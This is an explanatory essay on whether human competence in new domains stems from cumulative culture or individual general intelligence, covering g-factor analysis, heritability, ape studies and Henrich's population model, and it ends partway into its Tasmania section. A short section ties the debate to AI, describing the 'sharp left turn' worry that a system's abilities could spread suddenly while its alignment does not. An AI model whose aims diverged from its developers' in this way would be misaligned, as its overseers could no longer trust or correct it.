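# Cumulative Culture, Cognitive Gadgets and the Source of Human Competence in New Domains

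## The puzzle of human competence in new domains

Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change and areas under curves. A student today can learn the basics in about a year, though the student is very unlikely to be cleverer than Isaac Newton or Gottfried Leibniz, who separately put the method together in the late seventeenth century. Mathematicians took centuries to reach that point because they first needed numerals, algebra and a way of drawing equations as curves.

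She doesn't have a newer kind of brain either. *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, describes how Simon Neubauer and his colleagues scanned fossil skulls and made virtual casts of the space inside. The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and held brains of around 1,400 millilitres, which is within today's range. The rounded shape of the modern brain came later, some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even the latest of those dates is roughly 30,000 years before anyone could write. Casts show a brain's size and outline but very little about its wiring, so later changes inside the skull remain possible.

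Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued in 1870 that it gives a species only what it needs. Foragers had no need of philosophy, he reasoned, yet each had a brain "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), rejects that conclusion but still asks why people can do science, mathematics and law, when their ancestors had no occasion to do them and would have gained no advantage in survival or reproduction from doing so.

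Some researchers think people are competent in new domains because each person has a powerful general ability to work things out. Others think people get most of their competence from earlier generations, through teaching, imitation, tools and books.

### The terms

A novel domain is a field of activity that did not exist while the human brain was evolving. Chemistry and programming are novel domains, but tracking an animal and judging whether a neighbour will return a favour are not.

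In *Culture*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2020) defines social learning as learning with the help of another animal or of something that the other animal has left behind. It can be as simple as a snail finding prey by following another snail's slime trail.

"Culture" is harder to define (two anthropologists counted 164 definitions in 1952). Biologists often use the word for behaviour that the members of one group share, and other groups lack, because the members learned it from one another. The regional song dialects of birds fit this definition. Differences between groups can also have other causes, such as food supply. Some rats on the banks of the Po in Italy dive for molluscs while other rats nearby do not, and Bennett Galef's research, which Heyes recounts, suggests that the rats dive where there is little else to eat. Human culture includes knowledge, tools, notations and learned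 ways of thinking.

Cumulative culture is socially transmitted knowledge and technique that people improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets out minimum conditions for it: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the new version, the new version works better, and the cycle repeats. A person who learns a knot, finds a better way to tie it and teaches that way to others completes one cycle. Researchers call the retention of each improvement the ratchet effect. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) gives the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as examples of results that no individual could have produced alone.

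A mental ability is domain-general if it works on many kinds of problem. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) contrasts such abilities with specialised ones. For example, a species that hides food may have an excellent memory for places without being unusually good at anything else. Working memory, which holds a few items in mind while a person uses them, is domain-general because it helps with both mental arithmetic and following directions. General intelligence is a capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. A person uses it to work out what a pressure cooker does from its valve and seal, having never seen one before. Psychologists usually estimate general intelligence using the g factor, a statistical summary of the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests.

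### The cultural argument

The case for culture has four premises. Heyes, the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, and the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have each supplied parts of it.

1. People without inherited knowledge do poorly in unfamiliar domains.
2. Populations build up competence that no member could have produced, often without full understanding.
3. People learn many of the thinking skills involved from others.
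4. Training adds these skills without replacing untaught intuitions.

The conclusion is that competence in novel domains comes mainly from cultural inheritance and not from an individual general intellect.

*The cultural niche* (2011) argues that people do poorly without inherited knowledge. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where monthly temperatures in winter average between −25 and −35 °C. Survival requires tailored caribou-skin clothing, a snow house, a soapstone lamp that burns seal fat, and a harpoon, along with the knowledge of where to stand with it. They doubt that anyone could work all this out alone, and they point to well-equipped explorers who died there. The argument is persuasive about the Arctic, but it is less clear whether it applies to chemistry, because a castaway's mistakes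 quickly do harm and leave little time for experiment, whereas a chemist can usually try again.

The premise about populations rests on the idea of a collective brain, which Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) describe in *Innovation in the collective brain* as a population whose members learn from one another and so produce innovations together. They argue that no human alive could recreate their own world in a lifetime, and few people would dispute that. The clause about understanding is more disputed. Boyd and colleagues describe Fijian food taboos that keep pregnant and nursing women away from several toxic marine species. The taboos reduce fish poisoning, and the women who observe them give quite different explanations of why. But someone could accept that nobody knows how to make every part of a telephone and still think that each part came from somebody who understood that part very well.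 Derex treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

Working with numbers is the easiest example of a learned thinking skill. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) reports that many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many". Others counted on parts of the body and stopped at 10, 12, 17 or 28. Written numerals, place value and a sign for zero came later, and European elites resisted the zero when it reached them. Schoolchildren now solve problems that the cleverest adults of earlier societies could not have solved. Heyes goes much further, arguing that even imitation and the understanding of other minds are products of culture, which children build through dealings with adults. If she is right, the rival account is somewhat weakened, because part of what looks like raw individual intellect would itself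 be culturally inherited.

The premise about intuitions draws on Pinker, an opponent of the cultural argument, who lists what people believe about the world before anyone teaches them otherwise. Their physics resembles the medieval theory of impetus, on which a moving object carries a push that gradually runs out, and they think that each living thing has a hidden essence. Pinker uses the list to show that science does not come naturally. The premise makes the stronger claim that such intuitions persist even in people who have mastered the science. If they do, a physics degree seems to add tools without replacing the older beliefs, which is less like the work of a general intellect that revises its beliefs wherever they are wrong. The cultural argument would be weaker without this premise, but it could still hold.

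### The rival account and the mixed view

On the domain-general account, human competence in new domains comes mainly from what individuals discover, and culture stores and spreads their discoveries. In Pinker's version, plants and prey animals evolve their defences over many generations, while humans can reason about cause and effect and defeat those defences within a lifetime. He quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on a group of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked an armadillo in its burrow and could not find it. After they had dug several holes without success, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened at the ground for the knot, marked the spot, and dug up the armadillo at the first attempt. Earlier generations had handed down some of this technique, and the hunters improvised the rest.

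To explain how a mind that evolved to deal with things like armadillos can also do calculus, Pinker adds what he calls metaphorical abstraction. People say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred or that a light went from green to red. He takes this as a sign that the mind reuses its machinery for space and force on abstract subjects. The reuse works because the logic carries over. An object's position behaves like the value of a variable, and a push behaves like a cause. A mind that can do this, and can combine the results into larger structures, has the basic elements of scientific thought. Pinker's account starts from specialised abilities that people put to general use, while other psychologists would start from a single broad intelligence. Both accounts place the source of the competence in the individual.

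Many researchers on both sides accept some of each account, and on this mixed view intelligence and culture each increase the other's effect. Pinker holds that know-how, language and cooperation each raise the value of the other two. Muthukrishna and Henrich list "smart ancestors" among the conditions under which cumulative culture takes off. Richerson and Boyd (2020) argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that fairly weak individual intelligence can outdo any single genius when a whole population applies it generation after generation.

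This multiplication has limits, however. Boyd and colleagues describe a result from evolutionary models in which the only benefit of copying is that it saves the effort of finding things out. Copiers do very well while they are rare, so copying spreads. Soon copiers are copying other copiers, and because conditions change, more and more of what they pick up is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until it works no better than learning for oneself, and by then the population is no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. Culture makes the population better adapted on average only if it helps produce better information. That can happen when people copy selectively, make small improvements to what they copied, or choose the most successful person as their model. Individual ability also matters. In the model of *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*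 (2026), social learning takes hold only in a middle range of individual capacity, because below that range nobody produces cues worth copying and above it nobody much needs them.

If the mixed view is right, the word "mainly" in the cultural conclusion is hard to interpret. A field's area is its length multiplied by its width, so it can't be attributed mainly to either one. But if two fields have the same width, any difference in their areas is due entirely to length.

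### Necessary, sufficient, or the source of a difference

Almost everyone in the dispute, including Pinker, accepts that culture is necessary for calculus, in the sense that nobody would be doing it without inherited knowledge. Nobody believes that culture is sufficient, which would mean that any learner with access to the lessons would master them. No one has taught a chimpanzee calculus, and Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds.

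Having culture does not by itself explain the difference between humans and other apes, because other apes have it too. Some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts with tools that other groups do not use, and field researchers have identified more than 20 behaviours that vary between groups of orangutans. Cumulative culture is a better candidate for explaining the difference, because it has been found unambiguously only in humans, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on cultural evolution.

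Yet improvement can build up across generations with very little brainpower, as an experiment with pigeons shows. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, whose work Heyes describes, released a homing pigeon twelve times from the same site, paired it with a novice for twelve more flights, then replaced the older bird with a new novice, and continued to a fifth generation. Routes kept getting more efficient down the chain, while single birds and fixed pairs that flew the same sixty flights soon stopped improving. Derex notes that animal cases typically lack a sustained increase in complexity, so we still need to explain why humans have it. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, look for an explanation in the fluid, many-layered social life of hunter-gatherers. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model brains that evolve to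 acquire and manage knowledge, with larger brains and larger stocks of knowledge supporting each other. A cultural difference between humans and apes may therefore rest partly on a difference between individual minds.

The explanation for a difference in competence depends on who is being compared. A physicist today and a forager of 35,000 years ago have similar brains but enormously different cultures, so culture is the obvious explanation for what only the physicist can do. Two students in the same calculus class receive the same lessons, and the gap in their marks has more to do with aptitude, effort and preparation. A human and a chimpanzee differ in both brain and culture. Evidence from one of these comparisons does not settle another, yet much of the literature switches between them without notice.

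### Why the question matters for AI

People concerned with AI care about this dispute because humans are the clearest precedent for a species or system becoming competent in many fields in a short time. If human competence came mainly from general intelligence, a trained system whose general ability passes some threshold might become capable in many domains at once, including some for which its developers never trained it. The worry known as the sharp left turn is that this could happen suddenly, and that the system's alignment, meaning the fit between its aims and its developers' intentions, would not spread along with its abilities. If human competence came mainly from cultural inheritance, a system's abilities should depend on the material it learned from and be patchy where the human record is thin. Those abilities could still spread quickly, because developers can train a model on a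 large part of the record in months, while a child takes in a small part over some twenty years.

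## General intelligence as an explanation

People have to learn whatever a culture passes on. A baby born to herders and adopted by engineers can grow up to be an engineer. Natural selection cannot have prepared any baby for jet engines or software, so the ability that lets children learn about them must be fairly general. This is the strongest argument for the domain-general account, because the cultural account also depends on such an ability.

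The account's other claim, that new knowledge starts with individuals, is more disputed. Pinker wrote in 1997 that inventions exist because "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Henrich and Muthukrishna quote the line as an example of what they call the myth of the heroic brain. A defender of Pinker can accept that most inventions combine older ones and still point out that somebody had to notice that the combination would work.

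### Three claims under one name

People use "general intelligence" for at least three things, and they often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported the others.

The g factor summarizes correlations between test scores, so it describes differences between people. "General intelligence" can also mean a capacity, shared by nearly all humans, to learn almost anything that another human can learn. The g factor does not measure this capacity. If everyone were equally able, test scores would hardly vary and g would vanish along with the correlations between tests, but everyone could still learn to read.

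In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently, as efficiency in acquiring new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what the learner started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. By this standard, a program that needs millions of games to play decent chess is less intelligent than a person who needs a few hundred. Culture makes this efficiency harder to judge. A student who learns calculus in a year looks very efficient, but less so if her previous decade of arithmetic and algebra counts as experience.

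### Getting g out of a table of correlations

Suppose a large group of people take three tests, and their scores correlate as shown below. A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other at all.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

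If the tests are related only because each depends partly on one hidden quantity, g, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. A test's loading is its correlation with g. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one cancels the other tests' loadings and leaves the square of vocabulary's loading: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8, and the same steps give 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles.

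A test's squared loading is the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, averaging about 50%. In real sets of tests the figure is typically 40–60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. A person's g score is a weighted average of their test scores.

A single factor can nearly always account for the correlations among three tests, so a fourth test is needed as a check. If a test of mechanical reasoning correlates at 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading on g should be 0.5, and it should correlate at 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with puzzles. If the observed correlations match these predictions, a single factor fits. Real tests also form clusters, with verbal tests correlating especially well with one another, so psychologists usually place g above several narrower factors.

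### Other ways to produce the same pattern

A good fit shows that one hidden cause could produce the correlations, but other arrangements could too. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) borrowed one from ecology in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Some lakes may do better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish, because their parts help one another and not because of any single substance.

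In their model, called mutualism, a mind consists of 16 processes, such as memory and reasoning, and each grows towards its own ceiling. The researchers drew every simulated person's ceilings independently, so a high ceiling for memory didn't make a high ceiling for language more likely. They let each process help the others to grow. For instance, better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient.

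In the main version, growth stops when each process reaches its own ceiling plus one-twentieth of the combined level of the other fifteen. Solving the sixteen equations together gives:

final level = (own ceiling + 0.2 × sum of all sixteen ceilings) ÷ 1.05

The sum is the same for every process in a person, so someone with a slightly higher sum is better at everything. The algebra implies a correlation of about 0.51 between any two processes. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, the correlations were near 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted them well. The correlations disappeared when they removed the mutual help between processes. But high scorers in this model don't need to have anything in common, since one may have an exceptional ceiling for memory and another for language.

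Conway and colleagues derive g differently, using process overlap theory. Each test item calls on several mental processes. Some are attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, which many kinds of test need. Others deal only with words or only with shapes. No process is common to every item, but the processes overlap enough to make the scores correlate. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 200 unrelated abilities, 50 of which involved attention. A verbal item drew on about six attention abilities and fourteen verbal ones, while a reasoning item drew on about fourteen attention abilities and six others. They ran the simulation 200 times, and the standard model with g at the top fitted the results well, even though none of the simulated people had a general ability.

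The theory also treats attention as a bottleneck. Conway and colleagues calculate a person's chance of solving an item by multiplying the person's chance of coping with its attentional part by the person's chance of coping with its specialised part. Someone who is good with shapes might have a 90% chance on the specialised part of a shape item, but with only a 20% chance on the attentional part, they would solve just 18% of such items.

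In the simulation, three kinds of attention process each helped to predict g. But when the team reanalysed three existing datasets, only one of these kinds did, which they attributed mainly to how earlier researchers had measured attention.

g may reflect one mechanism or several, and we cannot tell which from the correlations alone. Mutualism matters more for the dispute about culture, because people teach some of the skills that help other abilities grow, such as reading and strategies for remembering. If mutualism is right, part of g may come from culture.

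### Ability and achievement

Whatever produces g, people with high scores tend to do better in training and at work. Researchers dispute how much better. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51, which would mean ability accounts for about a quarter of the differences in performance between workers. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put it at 0.31, or about a tenth of the differences.

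Much of the gap comes from a correction for range restriction. Suppose a firm tests its applicants and hires only the top scorers. Because the people it hires have similar scores, the test seems to predict very little among them, even if it predicted performance very well across the whole pool. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object that researchers estimated the correction from studies of applicants and then applied it to every study, although about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had rarely chosen those workers by the test being studied, so the correlations in those studies usually needed little correction.

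Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, replies that the range of ability among workers is narrow anyway, because people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability and employers select for ability indirectly when they ask for a degree or hold an interview. He adds that the lower figure combines simple jobs with complex ones, where ability matters more. He is probably right that some narrowing goes uncorrected. Even so, 0.51 now looks hard to defend, since *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives a corrected figure of only 0.22 for data from this century.

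Job performance is only a rough guide to competence in a new domain, because experienced workers mostly do familiar things. Success in training is a closer measure, and Kulikowski notes that ability scores predict that too. Sackett and colleagues find that tests of job knowledge predict performance better than ability tests do, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.31 respectively. This difference could support the cultural explanation, but Kulikowski argues that ability matters because abler people acquire job knowledge faster. If so, knowledge tests partly measure the effects of ability.

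Differences in ability also seem to matter among the most able. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave the SAT, an American college entrance test, to children of about 12 or 13. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) looked at 1,586 of these children more than 25 years later, all of whom had been in the top 1% for their age. Among those with the same level of education, the ones with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to hold a patent or to have published scientific work. Extra ability seems to keep helping throughout that range. Still, a maths score at 13 also reflects years of lessons and whatever help a child had at home. These children also grew up with good access to existing mathematics, so the study can't show what they would have invented without it.

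### General intelligence in other animals

General intelligence alone probably does not explain why humans do science, because other animals seem to have it too. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found signs of a general intelligence factor, called g, in several species. Mice are the best studied. When researchers test them on tasks such as finding their way through a maze or telling smells apart, one factor generally explains 30 to 40% of the differences in their performance, which is not far from the human figure. Mice with high g also did better on tests of reasoning, and differences in fearfulness did not account for the pattern.

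The evidence on great apes is mixed. One team found a g factor in 99 chimpanzees, but another found none in 106. Psychologists needed data from thousands of people before they could roughly agree on the structure of human ability, so samples of this size may be too small to settle the question. Comparisons between species are more consistent. Across 62 primate species, a single factor explained 65% of the variation in innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extraction of hidden food, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it.

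The inclusion of social learning in that list makes culture harder to separate from intellect. Burkart and colleagues point out that even an animal that copies others has to practise for itself, so selection for social learning should also improve individual learning. They favour a cultural explanation of how general intelligence evolved, in which young animals build their skills with the help of social contact.

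Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait of the mind, so it can't support conclusions about how minds evolved. The rival models of human g support this objection. But if Burkart and colleagues are right, humans are special at most in how much general intelligence they have.

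### Apes raised by humans

The main argument for a difference in individual intellect compares an ape and a child raised in the same human home. Both are surrounded by human toys, teachers and language, but only the child might become a scientist. Since the culture is the same for both, something in the brain must differ.

In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee of about seven months, and raised her for nine months alongside their slightly older son, Donald. At first Gua was ahead of him in several ways, including responding to simple commands. She never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls. Keith and Catherine Hayes later spent several years trying to teach a chimpanzee called Viki to speak, and she learned about four barely intelligible words.

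Apes have poor control of their voices, so later researchers turned to signs and keyboards. The best-known result comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who began to use a keyboard of symbols after watching researchers try to teach it to his adoptive mother. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues tested him on 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd. He carried out 72% correctly, while a two-year-old girl managed 66%. Children soon move well beyond that level, but Kanzi did not.

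The cultural side can accept all of this, because it never claimed that ape and human brains are the same. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that humans gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and that these evolved for learning from others and passing knowledge on, "not for individually solving problems". Heyes allows for a small genetic "starter kit" that makes human babies more sociable. Toddlers also outdo apes most clearly on social tasks. On this view, a home-raised ape lacks the inclination to copy closely, attend to a teacher and keep practising something because other people do it.

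If poor copying were all that held apes back, an ape that copied well should get much further. Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger came close to testing this in 1993. They demonstrated actions on unfamiliar objects to three apes raised among humans, three raised by their own mothers, and a group of toddlers. The apes raised among humans copied about as well as the toddlers and far better than the other apes. Upbringing clearly improved a skill that many people had thought innate, which supports the cultural side on that point. But Kanzi was one of the apes raised among humans, and he did not go on to learn arithmetic or writing despite copying well.

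Copying an action on a toy is far less demanding than ten years of school, and Kanzi may have lacked the motivation, memory or grammar for schooling. A handful of animals is too few to determine which. Their record is evidence against the simplest cultural reply, that apes need only learn to copy. A broader reply, that they also need language, patience and an interest in being taught, fits the facts better. However, the more requirements it adds, the harder it is to distinguish from the claim that humans are generally more intelligent.

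### Heritability

Twin studies seem to offer another reason to credit competence to the individual. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences explain, and researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal ones. Burkart and colleagues note that the heritability of g can be remarkably high when nobody in the sample has had a very bad environment. Many readers take this to mean that intelligence comes mainly from genes and only slightly from culture.

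Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, explain why that doesn't follow. Suppose genes contribute 4 units of variance to children's reading scores and upbringing contributes 12. Heritability is then 4 out of 16, or 25%. If all the children then get the same good lessons, so that upbringing contributes only 1 unit, heritability rises to 4 out of 5, or 80%, though no gene has changed and every child may be reading better than before.

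Something very similar happens in real schools. Among Australian twins, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 in first grade. Among Swedish and Norwegian twins, it was 0.33 in kindergarten and 0.79 in first grade. Australian kindergartens teach children to read, but Scandinavian schools wait until first grade, so before then a Scandinavian child's reading depends largely on what the parents do at home.

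Reading is itself a new domain, and no child could do it without a writing system passed down by earlier generations. Reading ability still had a heritability of about 0.8. Mathematical or programming skill could likewise be highly heritable and still be entirely a product of culture. High heritability also does not rule out a large rise in everyone's scores, such as the one that occurred over the twentieth century.

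A uniform culture can also lower heritability if what people share makes up for genetic differences. Pale skin raises the risk of skin cancer, but it matters less where everyone wears sunscreen. Uchiyama and colleagues predict that the heritability of traits people learn from one another will be higher on average in culturally uniform societies than in diverse ones, except where culture compensates for genes strongly enough to reverse the effect. Zeng and Henrich (2021), in *Cultural evolution may influence heritability by shaping assortative mating*, add that culture affects who has children with whom. Testing such predictions will require new data, since 94% of the twin pairs in studies published between 1958 and 2012 came from Western populations.

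### Capacity multiplied by knowledge

Heritability measures how much of the variation within one population is due to genetic differences. The difference between modern humans and a distant ape-like ancestor can't be divided up in the same way to find how much of it is due to better brains. A made-up example shows why.

Suppose competence equals individual capacity multiplied by inherited knowledge. An ancestor has a capacity of 2 and knowledge of 1, which gives a competence of 2. A modern human has a capacity of 6 and knowledge of 100, which gives 600. How much of the gain of 598 we credit to each factor depends on which one we imagine rising first.

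| | Gain credited to capacity | Gain credited to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity rises first | 4 | 594 |
| Knowledge rises first | 400 | 198 |

Capacity accounts for less than 1% of the change in one case and two-thirds in the other, although both cases start and finish at the same points. In reality the two factors rose together in many small steps, and the share attributed to capacity depends on the path they took.

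Using ratios would help only if the units were meaningful. If capacity tripled and knowledge grew a hundredfold, those ratios are the same whichever came first, but nobody has a scale on which one mind has three times the capacity of another.

The example also treats the two factors as independent, and the home-raised apes show that they aren't. An ape with a capacity of 2, surrounded by 100 units of knowledge, should reach 200, a third of the human level. Kanzi fell far short of that. Learners benefit from the knowledge they take in, and how much they take in depends on their capacity. The stock of knowledge also depends on capacity, since earlier people had to learn it before they could add to it.

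Multiplying capacity by the stock of knowledge helps explain why both sides find their own evidence so convincing. Raising one person's capacity from 6 to 7 adds 100 units of competence where the stock is 100, but only 1 where the stock is 1. Stanley's gifted children grew up where the stock was enormous, so small differences in ability at 13 could become differences in patents and scientific papers by middle age. The same differences would have been much harder to notice in a society that counted "1, 2, 3, many".

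## Cumulative culture and the size of the population

A population has to build its stock of knowledge and can lose part of it, but multiplying capacity by knowledge takes that stock as given. Researchers on the cultural side argue that how much a population can build and keep depends heavily on how many of its members learn from one another, and Henrich has put that argument into an equation.

### What makes culture cumulative

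Cumulative culture must meet all of Mesoudi and Thornton's minimum conditions (variation, social transmission, improvement and repetition). A woman who improves her fish traps all her life but never shows them to anyone provides variation without social transmission, so her improvements are lost when she dies. Parents pick up fashions in first names from one another, but a fashionable name doesn't work any better than an old one. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food researchers introduced, but no meerkat has since improved the technique, so the habit is only a tradition.

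Michael Tomasello popularised the ratchet as a metaphor for cumulative culture in the 1990s. A ratchet is a toothed wheel that turns only one way, so it keeps its position when nobody is pushing it. Tomasello allowed that a group may likewise use an improvement unchanged for many generations before someone adds to it.

Boyd and Richerson proposed the stricter condition in 1996, that no one person could have invented the result alone. Mesoudi and Thornton leave it out of their minimum criteria for cumulative culture, but the argument that human competence comes from culture depends on it, because if one person could have worked everything out, culture would only save people time.

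Mesoudi and Thornton also list features they find in human culture but not, so far, in animal culture. One improvement may depend on an earlier one, as successive partial solutions to a mathematical problem do. A line of tools may split, as when hunters had both the bow and the spear-thrower for launching projectiles, and people may combine parts from different lines. They may also put a device to a new use, as shipbuilders did when they hung rudders on iron hinges originally used for castle and cathedral doors. One invention can also create demand for others, as cars did for better tyres.

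### Hard cases from other animals

Whether an animal's culture meets the stricter condition depends on what the animal could have found by itself. Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue in *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* that ape cultures consist largely or entirely of "latent solutions", behaviours that an ape could come up with on its own. On this view, seeing others crack nuts may get a young chimpanzee interested in nuts and stones, but the chimpanzee then works out the technique for itself. The more common view is that apes copy at least some of their techniques.

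In a 2024 experiment, Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box that released food after a sequence of actions. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open the box. In another 2024 experiment, Alice Bridges and her colleagues gave bumblebees a two-step box in which the first step earned no reward. Bees that had access to it for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers had to reward the first step temporarily to train demonstrators, but about a third of the untrained bees learned both steps from a demonstrator without that extra reward.

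Both experiments meet the condition of social transmission, but humans supplied the solution and no animal improved it. It is also hard to show that an individual could not find a solution alone. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* describes 40 four-year-olds who tried to build something very tall. They did not think of making a tripod, though they could make one after an adult showed them how. An adult working alone might still have thought of it. Similarly, a chimpanzee that fails for three months might succeed after a year.

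The homing pigeons that shortened their route over five generations come closer, because they meet all four minimum conditions. But a route home can't get shorter than a straight line. Mesoudi and Thornton found a similar limit in every animal experiment they reviewed, because each involved one behaviour with a fixed best form. Human technology has no obvious limit of this kind.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2025 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative. Derex explains that an open-ended system keeps producing new and increasingly diverse results. His *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2021) draws a similar distinction between making better use of the same natural phenomena and using additional ones. For example, a better candle still gives light by burning, while an electric lamp relies on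 a different phenomenon.

Derex suggests that open-ended culture may require abilities such as setting new goals and reasoning by analogy. Reasoning by analogy is close to what Pinker calls metaphorical abstraction. The proposal supports the domain-general account a little, since it implies that culture may need individuals with such abilities before it can keep expanding into new domains.

### The collective brain

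A population can know more than any of its members. Migliano and Vinicius describe a BaYaka population in Congo that collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. Such knowledge lasts only if new learners acquire it before the people who hold it die.

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that a collective brain innovates faster when more people learn from one another, when they copy more accurately, and when their attempts vary more. Teaching, a long childhood and writing all improve accuracy. Variety depends partly on how much a society tolerates people who do things differently. In a comparison of 68 countries, those whose people differed more in values and beliefs tended to innovate more, though a correlation across countries could have many causes.

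These factors can work against one another. If everyone can see and copy the same successful person, they may all do the same thing, which leaves less variety to choose from. Muthukrishna and Henrich expect real societies to keep benefiting from more contact, because their networks are much sparser than those in laboratory studies.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, combined population size, accuracy and variety in one model. In the model, N people each try to learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, by copying the best net-maker of the previous generation. Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" here includes knowledge, so the same reasoning could apply to a medical remedy.

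Copying is difficult, and most learners end up worse than the expert. The most common result falls short of the expert's by α (alpha), and β (beta) measures how widely learners' results spread. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the upper side. Because of that tail, the average result is about 0.577β better than the most common one, so the average learner ends up about α − 0.577β below the expert.

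Some learners do much better than average, and the more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, the best of N learners beats the average by about β × ln N. The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so increasing the number of learners from 100 to 1,000 raises ln N only from about 4.6 to about 6.9.

The next generation copies this best learner. Starting from the best person instead of the average one adds β × ln N to the average skill, and imperfect copying then takes away α − 0.577β. Putting the two together gives:

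change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is 0.577. The population keeps the skill only if the result is zero or more.

If α is 7 and β is 1, the average learner ends up about 6.42 units less skilled than the person they copy. For average skill not to fall, the best learner must exceed the average by at least that much, which takes about 616 learners. With 400 learners, average skill falls by about 0.4 units per generation, and with 1,000 it rises by about 0.5.

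A skill that is harder to copy has a larger α and needs more learners. The table shows what happens to three skills when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, with β kept at 1.

| Difficulty of copying (α) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 | Change per generation with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

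The two easier skills keep improving, but more slowly, while the hardest begins to decline. Henrich expects that decline to continue until people settle on a simpler technique that their smaller population can sustain.

Population size enters the equation as a logarithm, so small gains in accuracy can matter as much as large gains in population. Lowering α from 7 to 6 reduces the threshold from 616 learners to about 227, so slightly better teaching has the same effect as nearly tripling the population. Variety also has a large effect. With α at 7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowers the threshold to about 192.

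Henrich believes that people who surpass their teachers mostly do so through lucky errors and occasional experiments. The equation can explain why two populations of equally able people end up with different technology, but it would be the same if people surpassed their teachers through insight, so it can't show that individual ability is unimportant. More able learners would presumably lose less in copying, and they might also find more good variations.

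### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many sorts of net.

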